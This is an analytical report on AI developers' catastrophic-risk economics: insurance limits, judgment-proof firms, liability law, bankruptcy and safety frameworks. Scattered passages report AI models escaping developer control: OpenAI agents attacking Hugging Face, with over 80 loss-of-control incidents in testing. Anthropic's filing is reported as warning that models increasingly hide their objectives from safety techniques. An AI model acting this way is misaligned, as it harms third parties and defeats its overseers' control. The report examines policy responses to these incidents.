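Prices for layers of cover would be more informative. Suppose one insurer covers a company's first $25 million of losses and another covers the next $25 million at a rate on line of 0.5%. The second insurer must then think that the chance of a loss of $50 million or more is at most 0.5% a year. The price of each higher layer would put a similar upper bound on an insurer's estimate of the chance of a larger loss. For the invented launch, the useful quote would be for a layer near $10 billion, since that is the most the developer could pay, and AIUC's $50 million is only 0.5% of that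 amount.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist of nine criteria for new risks, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied it to generative AI in October 2025 and found that AI clearly fails three criteria, strains five and meets one. CSIS consistently lists maximum possible loss and unequal information as two of the failures, but it gives the third as loss frequency in its summary and as average loss in its main discussion. There are good reasons to doubt both accounts of the third failure.

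To be insurable, a loss must be random, meaning the customer can't choose to cause it. Losses from a chatbot's errors mostly meet this condition, and so do losses from an outsider's attack, but losses from knowingly exaggerating a company's AI to investors don't, because the company chose to mislead them.

A limit caps an insurer's maximum possible loss on a single policy, but an insurer with thousands of policies that all depend on the same model could still face claims on many of them at once.

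**Average loss.** CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. They had different causes, although CSIS attributes them all to AI systems that confidently generate false content. Criminals used a deepfake to deceive the engineering firm Arup in a $25 million case, and the copyright settlement concerned books that Anthropic had copied, not anything its model made up. The $110 million defamation claim against Google on the same list is a demand, not a loss. An insurer that priced these risks separately would face a narrower range for each, though probably still a wide one.

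American lawsuits over generative AI rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, which insures against them. AIUC's index of AI use grew faster, so lawsuits per use may have fallen. But people often sue long after the harm, so some lawsuits may not have been filed yet.

The customer knows how it uses AI, but the insurer mostly doesn't. As a result, the companies with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover (adverse selection), and a company may become careless once it has cover (moral hazard). A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the market found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers collected little information on AI use. Audits and tests can narrow this information gap for a chatbot, but they help less when a developer restricts access to its most capable model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The broker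 Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate such models.

The insurer and the buyer must be able to agree on a premium, and the coverage limit must be high enough to make the policy worth buying. The Geneva Association saw difficulties with both conditions, especially for smaller businesses.

**Public policy and law.** A society may not want insurance to pay for some harms, and the law may forbid it. For AI, the open questions are about harmful or biased content and changing regulation. A catastrophe insurer would have more trouble with the other criteria.

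Leung and colleagues shorten the checklist to six tests and apply them to specific threats. The last column below extends the same tests to the invented launch.

| Test | Chatbot's false statement | Failure of a shared model | Disaster from the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is random | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the developer knew of the fault |
| Insurer can estimate chance and cost | Yes | Partly | No, outside an invented example |
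| Losses are independent | Yes | No | No, one event could affect many policies |
| Largest loss has a bound | Yes | No | Only if the insurer caps its payment |
| Both sides accept the price | Yes | No | Unlikely at $300 million a year |
| Customer has no reason to cause or risk the loss | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the developer controls the safeguards |

Whether an AI risk is insurable therefore depends on the risk. Harm from a chatbot's false statements passes every test of insurability, while a disaster caused by the launch at least partly fails nearly all of them.

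### How a shared model changes the price

Accumulation risk can make cover expensive even when each customer's risk is small and well known. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the errors are independent, the insurer needs the same capital as for the 10,000 workshops, and that capital costs the same 10% a year.

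Now suppose that the losses come from faults in four models, each used by a different 250 of the businesses. Each model has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that costs every business using it $1 million. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year. But it pays nothing in 96% of years and at least $250 million in the others.

| | Independent errors | Four shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
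| Extra capital for a bad year | $15 million | $240 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $1.5 million | $24 million |
| Premium per business, before expenses | $11,500 | $34,000 |

(The capital in the last column covers the failure of one model. Two would fail in the same year less than once in 1,500 years.)

Selling more policies would not help, because new customers would mostly use the same four models. An insurer of storm damage can sell less in Florida and more in Ohio. An AI insurer could similarly try to spread its customers across models, but according to CSIS, insurers usually cannot see which models their customers run. The insurer in the example might have 250 or 900 customers on one model, and it would need to know the number to calculate the capital it needs.

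NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update suggest that ordinary cyber losses can also spread in this way, although CSIS argues that they do not, since a breach at one company does not automatically reach others with the same software. Shared models therefore look more like a worse version of a problem cyber insurers already have than a completely new one. Leung and colleagues point out a real difference from natural disasters. Insurers can relate hurricane damage to wind speed, but no comparable scale exists for a model that starts giving bad medical advice.

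Leung and colleagues also argue that a premium high enough to cover the largest possible shared loss would be more than customers would plausibly pay. The example suggests this may not hold for small amounts of cover. Its $34,000 premium is 3.4 times the expected loss, which is moderately above the average multiple on recent catastrophe bonds. At higher limits, the main obstacle is the amount of capital the insurer would need. If each of the 1,000 businesses bought a $25 million policy and could lose the full amount, one faulty model could cost the insurer $6.25 billion.

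None of the products Leung and colleagues examined covers this accumulation across many customers. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first by capping their total payments for one provider's failure or excluding such events. Munich Re's product design already gives it some protection. The insurer limits each guarantee, charges by volume of use, and receives regular reports that could show several systems getting worse at once.

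### How much cover developers have

The companies that train AI models have less insurance than their size would suggest. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Some people doubted that even this would be enough for the lawsuits it already faced. By comparison, a large company can buy several billion dollars of property cover, according to CSIS. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, acknowledged that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

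Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying it from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full amount, so insurers may have paid part of it. The settlement was the kind of large, single bill that insurance is supposed to cover, though it involved no injury or destruction.

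Both developers have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can have tax advantages and can buy reinsurance for part of its risk, but the firm's owners still pay for any losses that aren't reinsured. Using a captive would be a modest step toward pricing the risk, because the firm has to set aside a sum and choose a premium, although no outsider would have to agree to insure the risk at that premium.

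On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

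Companies include such warnings in prospectuses partly to protect themselves if investors sue. The passage gives no probability or dollar amount. The warning is still plausible, because even the $50 billion disaster in the launch example exceeds what Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover.

The prospectus also shows risk shifting to the developer. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, however large. It also reported rising costs for the insurance that covers its directors and officers against lawsuits. A developer that gives an uncapped indemnity acts as an insurer and takes on a risk that professional insurers usually limit.

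### Can't price it, or won't pay for it?

The lack of cover for large AI losses may mean that insurers cannot work out a price, or that buyers would refuse the price insurers have in mind.

The exclusions suggest that insurers can't price AI risk. An insurer that knew how much AI added to its claims could charge for it, but Berkley and others sought permission to exclude AI entirely. Lockton Re, the Lloyd's Market Association and Gallagher Re all say insurers are short of data. Still, some insurers do quote prices for AI, which is much easier when the policy has a limit. An insurer selling $25 million of cover doesn't need to know how bad an AI disaster could get, because it can't lose more than $25 million on the policy. Exclusions can also be a commercial strategy. Cyber insurers first removed digital losses from standard policies and then sold separate cover for them, and lawyers who advise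 insurers see the same plan for AI.

There is less evidence on what buyers would pay. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. Over 90% wanted cover for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. For a company that spends $200,000 a year on liability insurance, an extra 10% is $20,000, which buys $1 million of cover at the 2% minimum that catastrophe bond investors seem to want. That would pay for many chatbot errors, but the survey doesn't show that anyone would pay for protection against a disaster.

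Frontier developers can afford far more, but they may not need small policies. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The copyright settlement is about 1% of that, and a policy like OpenAI's would replace only 0.2%. A company that rich can reasonably bear such losses itself and avoid paying the insurer's risk load. But Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, so a loss of tens of billions could still do serious damage.

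Buyers' unwillingness to pay is enough to explain why there is no market for insuring the largest losses. In the launch example, the probability is known exactly, but insurance would still cost about three times what the launch earns, so better data on AI would not make it attractive. For ordinary business policies, lack of data is the better explanation, since the amounts are small and buyers seem willing to pay something.

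A lack of cover is therefore poor evidence that nobody can price a catastrophe. A quote for a few billion dollars of cover would be much more informative, even if the developer turned it down, because it would show what someone with money at stake would charge. The developer could then compare that with the figure in its own budget.

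## How much of a catastrophe would the firm itself pay for?

A developer that knew the exact probability and cost of a catastrophe could still leave most of that cost out of its budget, because a budget lists what the firm itself expects to pay. The firm pays for harm to other people only if someone makes it, and it cannot pay more than it has.

### A firm cannot lose more than it has

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this changes a firm's decisions. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Any accident causing more than $100 million in losses would cost the utility only $100 million, so it might build a plant that does more harm than good on average.

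In general, such a firm counts:

Cost to the firm = probability of the disaster × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

In the invented launch, the developer would expect to pay 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year, although the expected harm is $50 million a year. The launch therefore appears to earn the developer $90 million a year, but subtracting all the expected harm leaves only $50 million.

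On these numbers, the launch is worth making either way, but the error would change the decision if the model were more dangerous. If the yearly chance of disaster were above 1 in 500, the expected harm would exceed the $100 million that the launch earns. But the developer would not expect to lose money unless the chance were above 1 in 100.

Judgment-proofness also weakens the case for safety spending. Society loses least when the firm chooses the yearly spending x that minimizes

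x + p(x) × L

where p(x) is the chance of disaster at that level of spending and L is the harm. A firm that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets y are smaller than L, minimizes x + p(x) × y instead.

Suppose every $10 million a year spent on safety halves the chance of disaster from the launch. The developer's cheapest choice then depends on how much it has to lose.

| What the developer could lose | Cheapest safety spending per year | Yearly chance of disaster |
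|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| $20 billion | $4.7 million | 1 in 1,390 |
| $30 billion | $10.6 million | 1 in 2,080 |
| $50 billion or more | $17.9 million | 1 in 3,470 |

If the developer had less than about $14.4 billion to lose, it would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Shavell proved the general result that firms with few enough assets take no care, and that above that point their care rises with their assets.

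The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which gives it a stronger incentive to be careful because enough care removes its liability. If courts defined reasonable care as the $17.9 million in the last row, a developer with about $18.4 billion would spend that much, although it could pay for only 37% of the disaster. The developer with $10 billion still would not, because it would spend $17.9 million to avoid an expected cost of $10 million.

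Negligence leaves a different gap, because a careful developer owes nothing for the harm that remains after its safety spending. With $17.9 million of that spending, the expected harm is still $14.4 million a year, and the developer can ignore it when deciding whether to launch, no matter how rich it is.

A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $50 billion of cover on the launch would be $50 million a year, and four-fifths of that would cover harm the developer would not otherwise pay for. Shavell showed that a judgment-proof firm that cares only about its average profit would buy no cover even at a fair price. This may partly explain why there is no market for insuring the largest AI losses.

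Shavell (2005) examined one possible remedy, requiring anyone who takes part in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. A $50 billion minimum would make a developer take all the harm from the disaster into account. But it would also prevent the developer in the example from making a launch worth $50 million a year after subtracting all the harm.

### What American courts would make a developer pay

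Tort law governs when someone must compensate a person they have harmed but have no contract with. In the United States it is mostly state law, and negligence is the usual basis for a claim. A victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research institute RAND, concludes that careless developers already face substantial liability under these rules, especially if they fall behind the industry's best practices in testing and safeguards. It says liability is much less certain when someone else causes harm by misusing a model, and that states are likely to differ on it. That uncertainty affects many of the worst scenarios, because if someone uses a model to build a weapon, a court might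 hold only that person liable.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is too weak a standard. A victim usually has to point to a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make an advanced model safe. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying such models as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives, for which a company is strictly liable.

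Even under strict liability, a developer wouldn't have to pay for some losses. American courts usually don't make defendants compensate strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In Trout and colleagues' bad case, where an AI catastrophe sets off an economic slowdown, a developer would probably owe very little of the several trillion dollars of lost output, even if it could pay.

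Congress has not settled these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a clause would help most when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks someone. It might not apply to a weapon that a person deliberately builds with a model's help, and it would not increase the amount a judgment-proof developer could pay.

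Trout has argued that developers alone should be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, but only up to a fixed amount, much as American law limits what nuclear operators owe. This would make it clear whom to sue, but liability would give the developer no reason to count harm above the limit, just as it gives a judgment-proof firm no reason to count harm beyond what it can pay.

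### Harm that never reaches the developer's accounts

Victims may be unable to prove which system harmed them. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes this problem from judgment-proofness. A judgment-proof firm's liability is capped, while a "disappearing defendant" has its liability reduced by some proportion, for example because only half of the victims' cases succeed. If a court had a 50% chance of holding the developer responsible for the disaster, the developer's expected cost would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million.

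The two problems have different effects on safety. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the harm from the disaster from $50 billion to $20 billion, a reduction worth $30 million a year to everyone else. A developer with $10 billion would gain nothing from the safeguard, because it would lose everything either way. A developer that could pay the full $50 billion but expected to escape liability half the time would still gain $15 million a year.

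Trout expects the cause of harm to be especially hard to prove when many AI agents interact, and thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for such harm unless the law changes significantly.

Contracts can move liability from a developer to its customers. For example, a developer might require a deployer to cover any claims that result from the deployer's use of the model. But bystanders didn't sign the contract, so they can still sue the developer, and the deployer can cover only what it can afford. A business with $100 million can cover claims over a chatbot's false promises, but at most 0.2% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster. Some contracts instead move liability from customers to the developer, like the uncapped indemnities that Anthropic disclosed.

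A developer may also expect the government to rescue it because too many businesses depend on its models. If the developer in the example thought a rescue would let its owners keep $4 billion of their $10 billion, it would count only $6 million a year.

The executives who approve a launch may take even less of the damage into account than their company does. Trout points out that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. Over five years, the launch has about a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster. An executive who earns an extra $1 million a year from the launch, and would lose $50 million of shares if the company failed, would on average gain $5 million and lose about $250,000 over that time.

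If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the developer, so it would pay no damages. A firm that budgeted only for expected payments would therefore count human extinction as a loss equal to the company's value. The result would be much the same if a disaster left survivors but no working courts.

### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

In 2025, Trout tested whether AI companies were judgment-proof by asking which could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Trout chose this amount because it is about the most cover any one company can buy from private insurers, not because a disaster is likely to be that size. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could easily pay, but that the bill could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. Anthropic was a possible exception because it seemed the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money.

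Trout's figures are from when Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. By October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

| Developer | Financial position | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each (2025) | Yes |
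| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand (October 2026) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with growing losses (2025) | Perhaps, if investors added money |
| xAI | Computer chips worth about $4 billion, if it owns them, and a very rich backer (2025) | Probably, with its backer's help |
| Mistral, Cohere | Annual revenue of $30 million to $100 million (2025) | Probably not |

The older rows in the table may be out of date. For instance, xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to the *International Business Times UK*. Elon Musk's fortune is also less relevant than it might appear from the table, because shareholders normally don't have to pay their company's debts.

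The $20 billion test is too easy for a catastrophe. The next table compares the developer in the example with one that has as much money as Anthropic.

| Harm to others | Share that $10 billion would cover | Share that $131 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | 100% |
| $50 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 13% |
| $20 trillion, the estimated US cost of COVID-19 | 0.05% | 0.7% |

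A developer as rich as Anthropic could therefore pay for the disaster in the launch example. If a court would hold it liable, it would have reason to count all $50 million a year. Every AI company is judgment-proof for a pandemic, since even several trillion dollars of market value would cover only a fraction of the harm.

Anthropic may also have spent its $131 billion in cash before victims need it, since it has promised to spend about six times that amount on computing power. Suppose a disaster drove away its customers and it went bankrupt, with suppliers claiming $200 billion for broken contracts and victims claiming $50 billion. If all the claims ranked equally and none of the $131 billion had been spent, victims would get about 52% of what they claimed.

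### What claimants can expect from Character.AI

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Several families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the service. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

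The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little a failed AI company can leave for the people it harmed. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney when it filed. Disney wanted only a license to Character.AI's intellectual property. In December, Character.AI announced that another buyer had won the platform at auction for more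 than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer gets the business without its debts, and creditors must seek payment from the proceeds. The proceeds normally go first to lenders with collateral and to the costs of the bankruptcy. People with claims for injury or death usually share what remains with the other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

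The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain how the company will treat the lawsuits, so nobody outside the case can calculate the families' share. It could be small. For example, if $32 million were left for $50 million of ordinary debts, each creditor would get 64 cents on the dollar. If courts then added $100 million of damages to the debts, each creditor, including the families, would get about 21 cents. Operating losses further reduce the money available. At the August rate, the company would have lost about $14 million between its filing and the auction.

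### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also face liability before a catastrophe. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large. The complaint, summarized in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

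OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for the company, if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. Neither sum depends on how close any incident came to a catastrophe.

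The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Taking away the profits could strongly deter even a judgment-proof firm, because the firm only has to return what it gained. But it would be hard to work out how much OpenAI earned by testing its models without enough protection.

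Florida's suit against five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and includes a claim of strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing several companies in a group makes it harder for the group to keep its money in one and its liabilities in another. At least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users before Florida did.

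### Does reputation make up the difference?

A company that causes a disaster can lose customers, staff and market value as well as lawsuits. Trout considers Shavell's model too simple partly because it counts only a firm's current assets and ignores future profits and anything else its leaders value. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and concludes that other pressures, such as the race for market share, matter more. This is a guess about two people, and it also weakens the argument that reputation deters firms, because founders who would not respond to a $20 billion reserve may not respond to a fall in the share price either.

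The prospect of losing market value could strongly deter the most valuable developers. If the disaster in the example cut a third from the value of a company worth $300 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2025, its owners would lose $100 billion. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, their expected loss is $100 million a year, which is twice the expected harm to everyone else and as much as the launch earns.

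Whether the value would fall that far may depend on who gets hurt. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin 2008) found that companies caught misstating their accounts by American regulators had reputational losses more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. A likely reason is that false accounts hurt investors, who then demand better terms, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the company.

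By that logic, reputation should discipline a developer whose chatbot gives its own customers bad advice. It should do less to prevent a weapon from killing strangers, unless the disaster would also lead governments to restrict the developer's products. Trout similarly finds that markets do too little to discipline companies for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't their customers. Trout adds that an AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The developer that caused it would then bear only part of the lost value and would have no reason to consider its competitors' losses.

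Some developers have a legal reason to consider losses beyond their own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could therefore count the full $50 million in an investment decision. But the law doesn't specify how much weight to give it, and members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty.

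### Punitive damages after near misses

Weil's main proposal is to charge developers for catastrophes that have not happened. When an AI system causes harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger harm. The developer would pay for part of the catastrophe while it still had money and the victims were still alive to sue.

The launch example can show how large the damages would have to be. A disaster would leave $40 billion of harm unpaid, which is $40 million a year that the developer does not count. Suppose the same weakness has a 2% chance each year of causing a near miss with $10 million of damage. There are then 20 near misses for every disaster, and the calculation is:

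Punitive damages = unpaid harm in a disaster × disasters per near miss = $40 billion × 1/20 = $2 billion

With a 2% yearly chance of paying $2 billion, the developer expects to pay $40 million a year in punitive damages. Adding the $10 million it already counts gives the full expected harm. The developer can afford $2 billion, so judgment-proofness doesn't reduce what it expects to pay. Its managers would also have more reason to attend to the risk, since the chance of at least one near miss in ten years is about 18%, compared with 1% for the disaster.

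The court would need to know how likely an incident of this kind was to turn into a disaster, rather than the yearly chance of disaster, and it would have a real incident to examine. Its answer could still be badly wrong. If experts disagreed over whether the chance was 1 in 20 or 1 in 200, the damages could be $2 billion or $200 million.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil would require neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in the example they are 200 times the compensation.

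The proposal would work only for kinds of disaster that happen on a smaller scale first. A developer could also reduce its bill by preventing minor incidents without making the worst ones less likely, or by hiding incidents. California already accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. A developer that might owe $2 billion for each near miss would have a much stronger reason to hide incidents, so courts would need another way to find out about them.

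## What do AI companies and their customers do now?

No court yet makes developers pay for disasters that nearly happened, so each company largely decides for itself whether to count a possible catastrophe in its investment decisions. Companies keep the documents behind those decisions private, so outsiders have to rely on what companies publish, what they have visibly given up for safety, and research on how firms in general choose projects.

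### One hurdle rate for every project

In theory, firms should require a higher return from riskier projects. In *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital), Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) tested whether firms do this by studying conglomerates, which own businesses in several industries. They found that conglomerates invested too much in their risky divisions, as we would expect if a firm required the same return from every division. That return would be too low for the risky divisions and too high for the safe ones. Shareholders also did worse, by about 0.8% of the buyer's equity value, when their company announced that it was buying a riskier one.

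"Risky" here means that a business's value moves strongly with the stock market. The risk of a rare disaster barely affects this measure, because a dangerous business's share price can move normally for years before a disaster happens. Even a firm that set a separate rate for each division this way could therefore give the hypothetical launch the same rate as a harmless product.

In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber collected the discount rates that executives gave investors on conference calls. When the cost of capital fell, companies lowered their discount rates by much less, so the gap between the two has widened over recent decades. Companies with a larger gap invested less.

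A wide gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital gives little protection against a rare disaster. Suppose a developer's cost of capital is 8%, its hurdle rate for every project is 12%, and the launch costs $800 million up front. The launch earns $100 million a year, or 12.5%, so the developer approves it. After subtracting the $50 million of expected annual harm, the launch earns only 6.25%, which is less than the cost of capital. The developer rejects a harmless project that costs the same and earns 11%, even though it is the better investment once harm is counted.

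Neither study covers AI developers, which may decide differently. But if many finance departments don't adjust their rates for a risk they can measure from share prices, they are unlikely to adjust them well for a risk that has no historical record.

### Thresholds instead of dollars

Frontier developers manage catastrophic risk mostly through documents called safety frameworks, rather than through their budgets. A developer lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and commits to safeguards for any model that has them.

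OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

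The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI uses the dollar figure only to determine which harms the framework covers. It doesn't multiply the figure by a probability and subtract the result from a model's expected profit. The $50 billion disaster in the launch example would fall outside the framework unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

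Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly sets critical capability levels for the most serious threats in its Frontier Safety Framework, and begins adding protections before a model reaches them. In an update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described its assessments as ending in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This resembles an investment committee's decision about whether a risk is worth taking. The company frames the decision in terms of what a model can do and how severe the harm would be. In April 2026 it added further thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some areas.

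A threshold still affects the budget, because the developer has to pay for compliance:

Expected cost of the rule = chance of crossing the threshold × (cost of safeguards + profit lost while waiting)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that tests put the launch above a threshold. If they do, the developer would spend $10 million on safeguards and lose $25 million of profit by waiting three months. The rule's expected cost is 0.4 × $35 million, or $14 million. A finance department can estimate each of these numbers, which it can't do for a real catastrophe. But the expected cost would be $14 million whether the disaster would cost $50 billion or $20 trillion.

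The formula also gives the developer a reason to cross the threshold less often. The developer could do this by training a less dangerous model or by running easier tests. Either would save $7 million if it cut the chance of crossing from 40% to 20%, but only the less dangerous model would make anybody safer. This is a good argument for letting outsiders such as METR examine the tests.

OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and added security controls, and that it is now applying the same principle to the hacking abilities of its Astra models. This shows that thresholds can lead to more spending on safety, but not how much more, or whether OpenAI would have spent the money anyway. A rule about deployment can also come too late, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during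 a test.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Of these documents, Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, came closest to setting a hard limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined AI Safety Levels and the protections it considered necessary at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

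On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviewers, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

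*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that Anthropic let people believe otherwise, and says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

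The executive's remark can mean two things. If competitors would release an equally dangerous model anyway, a pause might prevent very little harm, and a developer that cared only about the public could reasonably decide against it. Or a pause might prevent harm but lose Anthropic too much business. Deciding against it would then be an ordinary trade of safety for profit, which would imply some price for the risk, even if nobody wrote it down. The remark fits both readings, so it leaves open whether the old limit was really a limit.

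Anthropic has also changed the policy often. The July version is the fifth in under five months, after one in February, two in April and one in May. Some revision is sensible when models improve this fast, but a limit restrains a profitable project only if the company keeps the limit when the project comes up for approval.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks, by Nolan's count. The company warns that its models might act outside its control and that they are getting better at hiding their objectives from some safety techniques. Nolan adds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Firms cannot use that figure in a budget because it has no time limit, and the same is true of the researchers' survey answers about extinction.

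Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, criticizes the filing for focusing on losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that it treats harms to workers or the public as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. His description is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, so its focus is weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions internally.

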